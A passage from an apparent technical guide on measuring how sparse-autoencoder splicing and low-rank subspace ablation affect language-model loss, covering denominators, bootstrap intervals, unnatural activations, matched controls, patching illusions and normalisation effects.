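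### What to divide by

The same change in nats can give very different percentages, depending on the denominator. For Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.94 nats for the intact model, 3.05 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer 12 activation, and 12.44 when that activation is ablated. Suppose that restoring some subspace lowered the loss with the reconstruction by 0.04 nats (an invented figure). That would be about 36% of the 0.11 nats that the reconstruction adds to the intact model's loss, but about 0.4% of the 9.50 nats that ablation adds.

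| Denominator | Value in nats | 0.04 nats as a share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice cost | 0.11 | 36% | How much of this dictionary's harm comes from its error in the subspace? |
| Cost of ablating the whole layer | 9.50 | 0.4% | How large is the harm compared with losing everything at this layer? |
| Clean loss | 2.94 | 1.4% | How large is the change compared with the model's ordinary loss on this text? |

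The splice cost is the right denominator for restoration. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) uses the same denominator for a different remedy. It keeps the dictionary fixed, fine-tunes the language model to work with it through a small weight update, and reports removing 30% to 55% of the splice cost. The drawback of this denominator is that it is smaller for a better dictionary. If a second dictionary had a splice cost of 0.05 nats, the same 0.04 nats would be 80% of it, though the subspace's error would be no more harmful than before.

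The loss increase from removing the subspace isn't part of the increase from splicing in the dictionary's reconstruction, and it can be many times larger. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing PC1 with its global mean raises loss about 51 times as much as the splice does. The loss increase from ablating the whole layer is a more sensible denominator for removal, provided both ablations use the same kind of replacement value. If the subspace is replaced with its position mean, the whole activation should be too. Many of the ablation losses published for loss recovered use zero instead, including those in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which compares dictionaries in three models.

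Dividing the change in loss by the clean loss doesn't give the share due to the low-rank component, because much of the clean loss comes from text that no model could predict with certainty. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses this denominator for its score and warns against comparing that score with ones based on ablation.

### Ratios of cross-entropy

Reporting that an edit raised cross-entropy "7.5 times" has the same weakness, because this ratio also divides by the clean loss. Dividing by the clean loss can even reverse the ranking of two models. In Delisle and Tan's splicing experiments, loss rose more in Pythia-160M than in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.159 nats compared with 0.115), but the percentage increase was smaller in Pythia (4.0% compared with 4.6%) because its clean loss was higher (3.95 nats compared with 2.51).

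If an edit multiplies cross-entropy by ρ, the increase in nats is

ΔL = (ρ − 1) · L(x),

so the conversion needs the clean loss on the same text. A ratio of perplexities is easier to convert, because the increase is simply ln ρ. For example, an edit that raises perplexity by 17% adds 0.16 nats whatever the clean loss was.

Deng and colleagues report that removing their bottleneck's component multiplies the loss by 7.5, and removing the top 24 principal components multiplies it by 2.8. Neuronpedia's clean loss of 2.94 nats for the same model allows a rough conversion to nats, though the text may not be comparable. Removing the bottleneck's component would add about 19 nats, for a loss of 22, and removing the principal components would add about 5.3. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would give a loss of only 12.5 nats. For the 7.5-fold increase to stay below that, the clean loss would have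 to be under 1.7 nats, which is low for ordinary web text.

The edited model therefore probably made confident wrong predictions, and a model can lose information without doing that. This makes 7.5 a poor measure of how much information the component carried, although it may accurately measure how badly the edit broke the model. If both removals were tested on the same text, they can be compared without knowing the clean loss. Removing the bottleneck's component raised the loss by (7.5 − 1)/(2.8 − 1), or 3.6, times as much as removing the principal components. Dividing 7.5 by 2.8 would give 2.7, but that compares the total losses rather than the increases.

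Even in nats, losses aren't directly comparable across model families, because the loss is an average per token and tokenizers split text differently. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens puts the models on the same scale.

### Uncertainty

Each token has a loss under all four runs, so the experimenter should subtract the losses token by token before averaging. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens, but the difference between two runs on the same token has a standard deviation of only 0.4 nats. With 18,000 independent tokens per run, comparing runs on separate texts would give a standard error of 0.032 nats, which would be too large to detect most restoration effects. Comparing them on the same text would reduce it to 0.003 nats.

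Tokens in a document are not independent, though, so the interval should come from resampling whole documents. For document d, let a_d be the summed difference in the numerator and b_d the summed difference in the denominator. The share is

s = Σa_d / Σb_d.

A bootstrap draws documents with replacement, recomputes both sums and takes the ratio, perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. Averaging a separate ratio for each token would be a mistake, because many tokens have a splice cost near zero and their ratios can be enormous. A quick approximation to the standard error is

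SE(s) ≈ √(Σ(a_d − s·b_d)²) / Σb_d.

Shares become unstable when splicing does little harm, because the splice cost is the denominator of this formula. If restoration gains 0.004 nats and the interval for the splice cost runs from 0.002 to 0.018, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 200%, even before allowing for noise in the gain. In that case, it is better to report only nats. Even when the splice cost is large, an effect can be too small to distinguish from noise. The bypass that Delisle and Tan trained for Gemma-2-9B reduced the splice cost by 0.0023 nats, or 2.8%. With the standard error of 0.003 nats from the example above, the uncertainty would be about 3.7 percentage points, and the reduction would be indistinguishable from zero. The same standard error would hardly affect the 44% reduction in Qwen.

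Resampling documents accounts only for variation in the choice of text. A claim about a type of dictionary, rather than one trained copy, also has to account for variation between training seeds. Delisle and Tan did this in a GPT-2 experiment on whether important latents recur across seeds. In each of 2,000 draws, they resampled both the ten seeds and 30 articles, using the same articles for every seed. The same procedure would work for a share of the increase in loss from splicing, and using the same articles keeps the comparison paired.

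A result can depend on very few tokens even when its interval is narrow. An average increase in loss of 0.1 nats might be 0.1 on every token, or 10 nats on one token in a hundred. In the GPT-2 experiment, when Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the loss at all positions, the 50 most important recurred in another seed only 5.5% of the time. Leaving the first position out of the loss raised this to 70% with the same dictionaries, so the ranking had depended heavily on that one position. Anyone reporting a share should calculate it with and without the first position, and state how much of the numerator comes from the 1% of tokens that contribute most.

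### Outcomes other than average loss

KL divergence from the intact model's predictions fits the same formulas. If K(v) is the average divergence when v replaces x, then K(x) = 0, and the shares become

restore first: 1 − K(x̂ + Pe)/K(x̂)

restore last: K(x̂ + (I − P)e)/K(x̂).

For the Neuronpedia dictionary, the KL divergence is 0.10 nats and splicing raises cross-entropy by 0.11 nats, so the choice between the two measures would probably matter little. It can matter more for other dictionaries. In GPT-2 dictionaries trained with the PC1 bypass, the top 50 latents recurred 65% of the time when Delisle and Tan ranked them by cross-entropy and 77% when they ranked them by KL divergence.

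Unlike loss, task accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 2 logits, and the errors inside and outside the subspace each reduce this margin by 1.5. Either error alone leaves the answer right, but both together make it wrong. Each part then has a restore-first share of 100% and a restore-last share of 0%. The margin is a better outcome to measure here because each error changes it.

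The choice of task can also reverse the conclusion. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations for four text-classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activation, 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone. Removing PC1 therefore didn't hurt the classifiers, although the language model can't run properly without it. Classifier accuracy measures what information can be read from the activation, but later layers may need a component for other reasons. A larger subspace may also hold information that classifiers need. Deng and colleagues found that removing their rank-24 component reduced topic classification accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, from 98.7% to chance.

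### What a report has to state

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* is a good model for describing the measurement itself. It calculates the splice cost over 409,600 tokens in 3,200 windows, and specifies the layer, the numerical precision and the zero vector used for ablation. For someone else to reproduce a share, a report also needs to describe the subspace and the order of restoration. The full list is:

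- **The model and the exact point of the edit.** "Layer 6" is ambiguous. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* uses one GPT-2 dictionary that reads the residual stream before block 6 and another that reads it after.
- **The dictionary.** This includes its width, number of active latents, training data and seed, and any rescaling before the encoder.
- **The projector.** The report should give the rank, the method and text used to choose the directions, and preferably the matrix U itself.
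- **The text.** Readers need the corpus, the number and length of the windows, the positions edited and the positions included in the loss. The text should not overlap with the data used to train the dictionary or choose the subspace.
- **All four losses, in nats, to at least four decimal places.** Neuronpedia's two-decimal losses are consistent with any splice cost from 0.10 to 0.12 nats. If the report uses an ablation cost, it should also give the ablated loss and the replacement value.
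- **The share and its interval.** The report should name the order of restoration and the units resampled, such as documents or seeds.
- **The numerical precision.** The joint removal of Qwen's top 50 latents overflowed in 16-bit floating point (float16), so Delisle and Tan reran it in bfloat16, which has a wider range but coarser steps. Near 3,000, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 16 apart, so adding back an error of 5 to a massive activation may change nothing.
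- **A run with the whole error restored.** Since x̂ + Pe + (I − P)e = x, this loss should match the clean loss. A mismatch larger than rounding would explain points to a mistake in the splicing code, such as a missing rescaling step.

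## Checking whether the damage comes from unnatural activations

An edit to the residual stream can raise the loss by deleting information or by giving later layers a vector unlike any the model produces by itself. The second is a form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Even replacing activations with the best constant may not avoid it, so the edited activations need separate checks.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small circuit in which an unnatural vector can change the output. The circuit takes a vector of four numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. If the units' outputs sum to more than zero, the circuit answers "class A". The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0)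 and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit's weighted input is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is zero or negative for all four vectors, so the unit outputs zero for every natural input.

Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then outputs 0.5, and the circuit outputs "class A". The edit had the intended effect, but only through a unit that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An ablation could likewise increase the loss through a hidden pathway.

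They suggest moving the edited vector to the nearest weighted average of natural class A inputs and running the circuit again. That gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to class B. But this check can also mislead, because an average of natural activations isn't necessarily natural. Here the new vector is the midpoint of the two class A inputs, and the circuit still doesn't classify it as A.

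### Distance from natural activations

The simplest diagnostic is the length of the edited vector x′ compared with natural activations at the same position. It catches gross errors, such as a missing rescaling step, but can't detect an unnatural combination of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance can:

D(v)² = (v − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − x̄),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations. It measures distance in standard deviations and takes correlations into account. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Replacing the first coordinate of (2, 2) with its mean gives (0, 2). The length falls from 2.83 to 2, but D rises from 2.05 to 4.59, because a second coordinate of 2 rarely occurs with a first coordinate of 0.

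The Mahalanobis distance cannot detect unnatural activations caused by mean-ablating principal components. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the squared distance D² is a sum of one term per component, and replacing a component with its global mean sets its term to zero. Over natural activations, D² averages exactly d, the number of dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. Mean-ablating 24 principal components would therefore lower the average to 2,280, so the edited activations would look slightly more typical than natural ones.

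Pooling all tokens creates a similar problem for massive activations. The LLaMA2-7B coordinate described earlier is about 2,557 at two tokens out of 4,096 and near zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 56, so the natural massive value is 45 standard deviations from the mean, while a zero in its place is almost exactly at the mean. Among massive values alone, the standard deviation is 141, and zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean. The mean and covariance should therefore come from tokens of the same kind, with tokens that have massive activations treated separately.

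Even then, D can miss gaps in the distribution. If a coordinate is always 10 or −10, a value of 0 has a D of zero even though it never occurs. The experimenter can detect such a gap by measuring the distance from x′ to its nearest neighbour in a large pool of natural activations and comparing it with the same distance for natural activations left out of the pool.

Grant and colleagues compared sets of activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into another. They tested three methods of editing activations, including replacing one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions. In each case, the edited activations were farther from natural activations than sets of natural activations were from each other.

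They also prove that swapping coordinates between natural vectors must eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the set of natural vectors is a box aligned with the axes. In a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Resampling a subspace swaps coordinates in the same way, even when all r coordinates come from one donor.

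An edit can move activations a large distance without doing harm. If the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 3 to 30 has no effect. An edit may also be harmless on one kind of text and harmful on another. In an extended version of their circuit, Grant and colleagues show that an edit with no visible effect lowers the threshold at which a separate context signal changes the answer, from at least 1 to 0.75. They recommend testing edits in different contexts, which for a language model means reporting the loss separately for code, dialogue and other kinds of text.

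### Removing the component gradually

Partial removal replaces the single edit with a series:

x′ = x − αP(x − a), for α from 0 to 1.

If a is a constant, all the information in the subspace remains at every α below 1. The values are closer together, but a later layer could be trained to stretch them back out. Any damage at α below 1 therefore comes from how the existing later layers respond to the changed values.

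For example, in the toy model from the section on ablation, the later layers set the log-odds of "is" to a coordinate's value minus 6. That value is 12 in singular texts and 4 in plural ones.

| α | Average loss, moving towards zero | Average loss, moving towards the best constant (6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

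At α = 0.75, moving towards zero gives values of 3 and 1. These still distinguish singular from plural, but both are below 6, so the model predicts "are" every time. The loss is 1.53, more than twice the 0.69 it would get by giving both verbs equal probability.

A loss curve that rises and then falls is the clearest warning sign. Increasing α never adds information, so if the loss is higher at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, the intermediate values must be causing harm. A flat start followed by a rise is harder to interpret. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations at layer 6 by up to 101 units, compared with an average distance of 82 between two natural activations. The change in predictions typically stayed small at first and then grew roughly linearly. Many kinds of perturbation usually produce this shape, so it doesn't show that an edit is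 unnatural.

### Comparing the loss with a uniform guess

A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability has a loss of ln V on any text, which is 12.45 nats for Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens. If an edited model's average loss is above ln V, the model gives the correct tokens less probability than a uniform distribution would, so it must be confidently predicting wrong ones. Losing information can't explain this by itself, because a model with no information could still give every token the same probability.

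The estimate of about 22 nats for removing Deng and colleagues' bottleneck component fails this test by a wide margin. But damage can pass the test and still come from unnatural activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose to 5,729. That is a loss of 8.65 nats, which is below the 10.4 nats for a uniform guess over 32,000 tokens. Setting the same activations to their mean had no measurable effect, so nearly all of the 7-nat increase came from using zero as the replacement value.

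Predicting each token by its overall frequency is a stricter baseline that also uses no context. Chen and colleagues report that inserting five SAEs at once into Llama-3.1-8B gave a loss of almost 10 nats, worse than this frequency baseline. The experimenter can calculate the baseline by measuring token frequencies in a separate sample and using them to score the test text.

An average loss can also hide confident errors on a minority of tokens. Comparing the number of tokens with a loss above ln V before and after the edit helps detect them. The count before the edit is needed because even an intact model sometimes has a loss that high.

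### Matched controls

Comparing the edit with a control shows whether it does more damage than expected for an edit of its size. But "size" has several meanings, and no control matches the edit in every sense.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate a random subspace of equal rank | Number of dimensions removed | Variance removed and distance moved |
| Ablate other directions with equal total variance | Variance removed | Number of dimensions |
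| Add a random vector as long as P(x − a) | Distance moved at each token | Nothing is removed, and the direction may be one in which activations hardly vary |
| Add covariance-matched noise of that length | Distance moved, and the typical mix of directions | Nothing is removed |

A random subspace of equal rank is a weak control if the tested subspace holds most of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1 holds 77.6% of the variance, while a random direction holds 0.04% (1/2,304) on average. Ablating PC1 therefore removes about 1,800 times as much variance as ablating a random direction, and moves the activation about 42 times as far.

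Suppose the model were equally sensitive to every direction and the damage grew with the square of the distance the activation moves. Delisle and Tan found that replacing PC1 with its global mean raised the loss by 0.184 nats, so doing the same to a random direction should raise it by about 0.0001 nats. We would therefore expect a negligible effect from the random direction even if PC1 were special only in its size.

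PC1 is by definition the direction with the most variance, so no other subspace of equal rank can match it. In Gemma-2-2B, the other 2,303 principal components together have only 22% of the variance. A random subspace would need about 1,800 dimensions to match PC1's variance, and removing that many would delete most of what the model has computed. The equal-variance control is therefore practical only for subspaces with a modest share of the variance.

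Equal displacement has the opposite problem. In Gemma-2-2B, removing PC1 moves the activation by a distance equal to about 42 standard deviations along a single random direction. A control that moved the activation that far along the random direction would be far less natural than the edit it is supposed to match.

Covariance-matched noise avoids this by concentrating the change in directions where activations normally vary. But in a model where PC1 dominates the activation variance, most of that noise would lie along PC1. To use the noise as a control for PC1, the experimenter should remove the PC1 component from each noise vector before rescaling the vector to the required length.

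Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, used distance matching to test a different low-rank edit. It took the activations of a whole prompt at one layer and kept only the strongest patterns across token positions. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof scaled two kinds of control, random projections and Gaussian noise, until they changed the activations by the same total distance. If H is the original matrix of activations, Ĥ the truncated one and R the unscaled control, the scaled control is

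H + (‖Ĥ − H‖ / ‖R − H‖)(R − H).

Scaling a projection this way can change its rank, so this control also matches distance but may not match rank. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, truncating the middle layers where activations were most compressed disrupted later comparisons between answer options more than truncating layers three blocks away. Given the matched controls, Eliasof attributes the effect only to that region of the network and leaves open which layers and directions are responsible.

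The same method works for residual-stream directions, but the noise should move the activations as far as the edit does at each token. If the distances match only over the whole prompt, we could end up comparing an edit concentrated on the first token with noise spread over hundreds of tokens.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. He called the reconstruction errors pathological because they changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Changing only the activation's length to match the reconstruction's had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not explain the difference.

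The random points moved equally far in every direction on average, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the later layers did not use half of the dimensions, half of the squared length of the random change would lie in directions that don't affect the output. SAE errors might do more damage simply because more of each error lies in directions the model uses.

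Lee and Heimersheim tested this on about 2 million tokens with two new baselines. One moved the activation along the difference between two Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the other moved it along the difference between two real activations. They confirmed that reconstructions changed predictions much more than random points did, but the effects of the new baselines were generally much closer to those of the reconstructions. At layer 6, SAE errors and covariance-matched noise produced nearly the same KL divergence, whatever the number of active latents.

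They also explain why neither baseline uses the activation under test. Earlier work had moved the current activation x towards another one. That change contains −x, so it partly erases the original, and it had a larger effect than the difference between two unrelated activations. The removal edit −P(x − a) also subtracts part of the original, while added noise does not, so removal may do more damage than matched noise even if the tested directions are not special.

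Engels and colleagues summarize Lee and Heimersheim's reply as showing that Gurnee's effect disappears with a better baseline. That goes further than the reply itself, which reports considerable variation between layers and leaves it unexplained. Lee and Heimersheim's result removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but it doesn't show that reconstructions are natural activations. It also concerns the whole error e, so the error inside one subspace, Pe, still needs to be compared separately with covariance-matched noise of equal length.

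### Fine-tuning the model around the dictionary

If a reconstruction x̂ harms the model because the later layers can't handle its values, training those layers should reduce the harm, but training shouldn't help if x̂ has permanently lost the necessary information. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this with a fine-tuning experiment. They kept the dictionary fixed and added a trainable low-rank matrix, called an adapter, to each weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. They trained these adapters on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the intact model's.

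Their 30% to 55% reduction in the loss added by splicing was measured on Gemma Scope dictionaries, with adapters only after the SAE. The adapters couldn't change x̂, so all the adapted model's information about the text still had to pass through it. At least part of the added loss was therefore avoidable without restoring any of the error. An adapter in just the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement, so a fairly simple correction may be enough.

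Two details support this reading. After adaptation, the model's later activations were slightly closer to the intact model's, which suggests that the adapters didn't create an entirely different computation. Most of the improvement came from changes of about 0.01 to 1 nat spread over many tokens, although the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

However, an adapter can also recover damage that unnatural activations didn't cause. A dictionary that returned 0.9x would lose no information, and an adapter could rescale its output. An adapter could also recompute a missing feature from other features or earlier tokens. Some of the gain may also come from ordinary fine-tuning. On the MMLU exam benchmark, the adapters raised Gemma-2-2B's score by 1.6 points with the SAE inserted and by 0.7 without it, with a standard error of 0.4 on each score. Measuring the adapted model's loss without the SAE would help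 separate this general improvement from better use of x̂.

The remaining 45% to 70% of the harm is not necessarily due to lost information either, because the adapters had not finished converging and higher-rank ones did better. The experiment gives only a minimum for how much of the harm training can undo.

The recovery was much larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where adapters lowered the loss with five SAEs from 9.88 to 2.94 nats. With these dictionaries, Chen and colleagues trained adapters in all layers, including those before an SAE. Earlier layers could then learn to write information in a form the dictionaries preserve, so this result does not isolate the effect of mismatch.

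The same method could test the removal of a low-rank component. The experimenter would replace the component with its position mean, train adapters only in later layers, and train a second set on the unedited model as a control. If the two losses ended up equal, the model could obtain everything the component held from the rest of the activations. A difference that longer training and larger adapters didn't reduce would suggest lost information.

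### The subspace-patching illusion

A subspace can also seem important because editing it creates a signal that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. Replacing its coefficient for x = 1 with the one for x = 5 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to carry the input, although the third unit hasn't changed.

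They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They trained a direction so that copying its coefficient between prompts would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

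| What they copied | Hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that selected later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the output weights map to zero, and copying the whole activation had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect three important attention heads made little difference.

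*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test would also reject a faithful direction. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its component along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with only this component changes it to 1.8.

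This calculation depends on leaving the shorter vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the subspace that the vector spans, which requires rescaling the vector to unit length. The output is then 5, the full effect. This removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen it. But the rescaled test can't distinguish this vector from the illusory direction in this example, because a network with one output depends on only one direction, so the test gives 5 for both.

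They are right more generally that a faithful direction can overlap with directions that later weights map to zero, because natural activations may vary along both. They also note that the MLP edit changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so an edit to one of them that shifts the model's preference by almost half is significant.

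The second coordinate of the vector (3, 2, 1) is 2, but in natural activations this coordinate is always zero. An effect that depends on it doesn't show how the network normally works, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for that effect.

The risk is much lower for a subspace chosen by reconstruction than for one trained to change behaviour. In the toy network, natural activations vary only along (1, 0, 1), so this is the direction of PC1, and replacing its coefficient gives another natural activation. For principal components in general, the covariance matrix sets a limit. Let n be any unit direction, and let the removed components have directions vᵢ and variances λᵢ. Replacing them with their global mean moves the activation along n by a mean squared distance of

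Σλᵢ(vᵢᵀn)² ≤ nᵀΣn.

The right-hand side is the natural variance along n. The typical shift along a dormant direction therefore can't exceed the natural standard deviation along that direction, which is very small. This limit applies to the average over tokens, so a few tokens may still move further.

The guarantee applies only to global-mean ablation with the principal components of the same activations. Zero ablation also shifts the mean, and principal components from another layer or corpus may tilt towards dormant directions. Dense latents and trained bottlenecks have no such guarantee. Directions chosen from the Jacobian carry the most risk, because they rank highly if the output is sensitive to them, even if natural activations don't vary along them. Trying many subspaces and keeping the one with the largest effect on the loss is also a mild form of training on behaviour.

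For any of these, the experimenter can take the directions to which the output is most sensitive and divide the edit's typical shift along each by the natural standard deviation of activations along that direction. A ratio far above 1 means that the edit is affecting the output through values the model rarely or never produces.

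## How normalisation layers exaggerate or hide the effect

Removing a component of the residual stream x can affect later layers in a way unrelated to the information the component held. A normalisation layer rescales x to a standard size before each attention block, each MLP and the final unembedding. If the component accounts for much of the length of x, removing it changes the scale at which later layers receive everything else.

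The two common normalisation layers are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √(Σ(xᵢ − μ)²/d + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, where r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

Here μ is the average of the d coordinates of x, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm. As Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, an analyst can fold γ, β and the subtraction of μ into the weights of neighbouring layers. The only nonlinear step left is division by σ or r, here called the scale, which the model computes separately for each token.

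### How removal enlarges what remains

Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the subspace, and let w = ‖Px‖²/‖x‖² be the subspace's share of the squared length of a token's residual vector x. Setting Px to zero leaves a vector of length √(1 − w) · ‖x‖. RMSNorm then divides by a scale that is smaller by the same factor, √(1 − w). Ignoring ε, this makes the part of x outside the subspace 1/√(1 − w) times as large as before when it enters the next block.

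| Share w | Length left | Enlargement of the rest | Enlargement of attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 17% | 5.8 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 3% | 32 | 1,000 |

The last column follows because an attention score multiplies a query from one token by a key from another. If both tokens have the same w, the part of the score that comes from the remaining features grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w), ignoring bias terms. Attention then concentrates on fewer tokens. At the final normalisation layer, the enlargement applies to the logits and makes the model more confident.

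For a replacement value other than zero, the factor is ‖x‖/‖x′‖, where ‖x′‖² = (1 − w)‖x‖² + ‖Pa‖². This factor can be less than 1, which shrinks the rest of the activation. Under LayerNorm, the factor is σ before the intervention divided by σ after it, and even zero ablation can shrink the rest. For example, setting the first coordinate of (3, 4, 5) to zero raises σ from 0.82 to 2.16 because it moves that coordinate away from the others.

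The share w is specific to each token and generally differs from PC1's share of the variance. In the earlier example, where the value along the direction is 1,000 at the first of 128 tokens and zero at the others, the direction holds 97% of the variance. Putting 0.97 into the formula gives an enlargement of 5.8, which is wrong for every token. If the rest of every activation has a squared length of 250, zeroing the direction enlarges the rest 63-fold at the first token and changes nothing elsewhere. Replacing the value with its global mean of 7.8 enlarges the rest 57-fold at the first token and shrinks it by 10% at all the others. Replacing it with the position mean leaves the scale unchanged at every token. These changes in scale may partly explain why the global mean did so much damage to Llama-3.1-8B and the position mean did none.

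The distortion can also grow from block to block, because each block adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Suppose the stream has a squared length of 100, of which 90 lies in the subspace, and a block adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the stream. The added vector makes up 4% of the resulting squared length in the intact model, but 29% if the experimenter has removed the subspace. Removing the subspace also changes the block's input, because normalisation enlarges the remainder. If the block's output grows in proportion, from length 2 to 6.3, it makes up 80%.

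Gemma 2 limits this growth by applying another RMSNorm to the output of each attention block and MLP before adding it to the stream. The length of the addition then depends mainly on learned weights, so in the example it would stay near 2. But the addition still makes up a larger share of a shortened stream, and an edit can also change the scaling in the extra RMSNorm layers.

### How normalisation hides a component

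LayerNorm removes the component of the residual stream along the all-ones direction. Adding the same number to every coordinate raises μ by that number, so x − μ stays the same. For example, LayerNorm turns both (11, 9, 10, 10) and (1, −1, 0, 0) into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) before applying γ and β. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every block reads the stream through LayerNorm, so ablating the all-ones component can't change the loss, however large the component is. RMSNorm turns the first vector into about (1.10, 0.90, 1.00, 1.00) and the second into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0), so the same ablation could raise the loss a lot in Llama, Qwen or Gemma. In a LayerNorm model, experimenters should subtract each token's μ before looking for candidate directions. Otherwise they may select a high-variance direction that has no effect on the model's output.

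Normalisation also hides large components from derivative-based measures. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove that when ε is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation has no component along that activation, because rescaling the activation leaves the loss unchanged. At a token with a massive activation, PC1 is nearly parallel to x, so a ranking based on derivatives of the next component that reads x will put PC1 near the bottom. Removing PC1 completely could still make everything else many times larger after normalisation.

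Rescaling can also compensate for what an ablation removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair, in which later parts of a model offset the removal of an earlier one. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from other texts and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output adds to that logit. In the last layer, one might expect the two to match. But if S and S′ are the final scale before and after the ablation, the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), where ΔDE is the change in direct effect at the original scale. The logit therefore changes by

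Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributed 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the normalisation scale by 2% (S/S′ = 1.02), the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, and the head appears to have lowered the logit even though it raised it.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They suggest that heads with a large direct effect tend to write in directions where other components have already written, so removing their output shortens the stream. Across many layers of several models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough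 indication. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which discards cases where rescaling made the effect of removing the head worse. They also measured only the correct token's logit. Cross-entropy depends on the other logits too, and scaling up all the logits raises the loss wherever the model prefers a wrong token.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison for GPT-2 small. The paper calculates how much each attention head adds to the correct token's logit by subtracting the head's output, once letting the final LayerNorm rescale the result and once holding the scale at its original value. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. A single head is a much smaller part of the stream than PC1, so ignoring the change in scale is even less safe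 for a dominant direction.

### Separating scale from content

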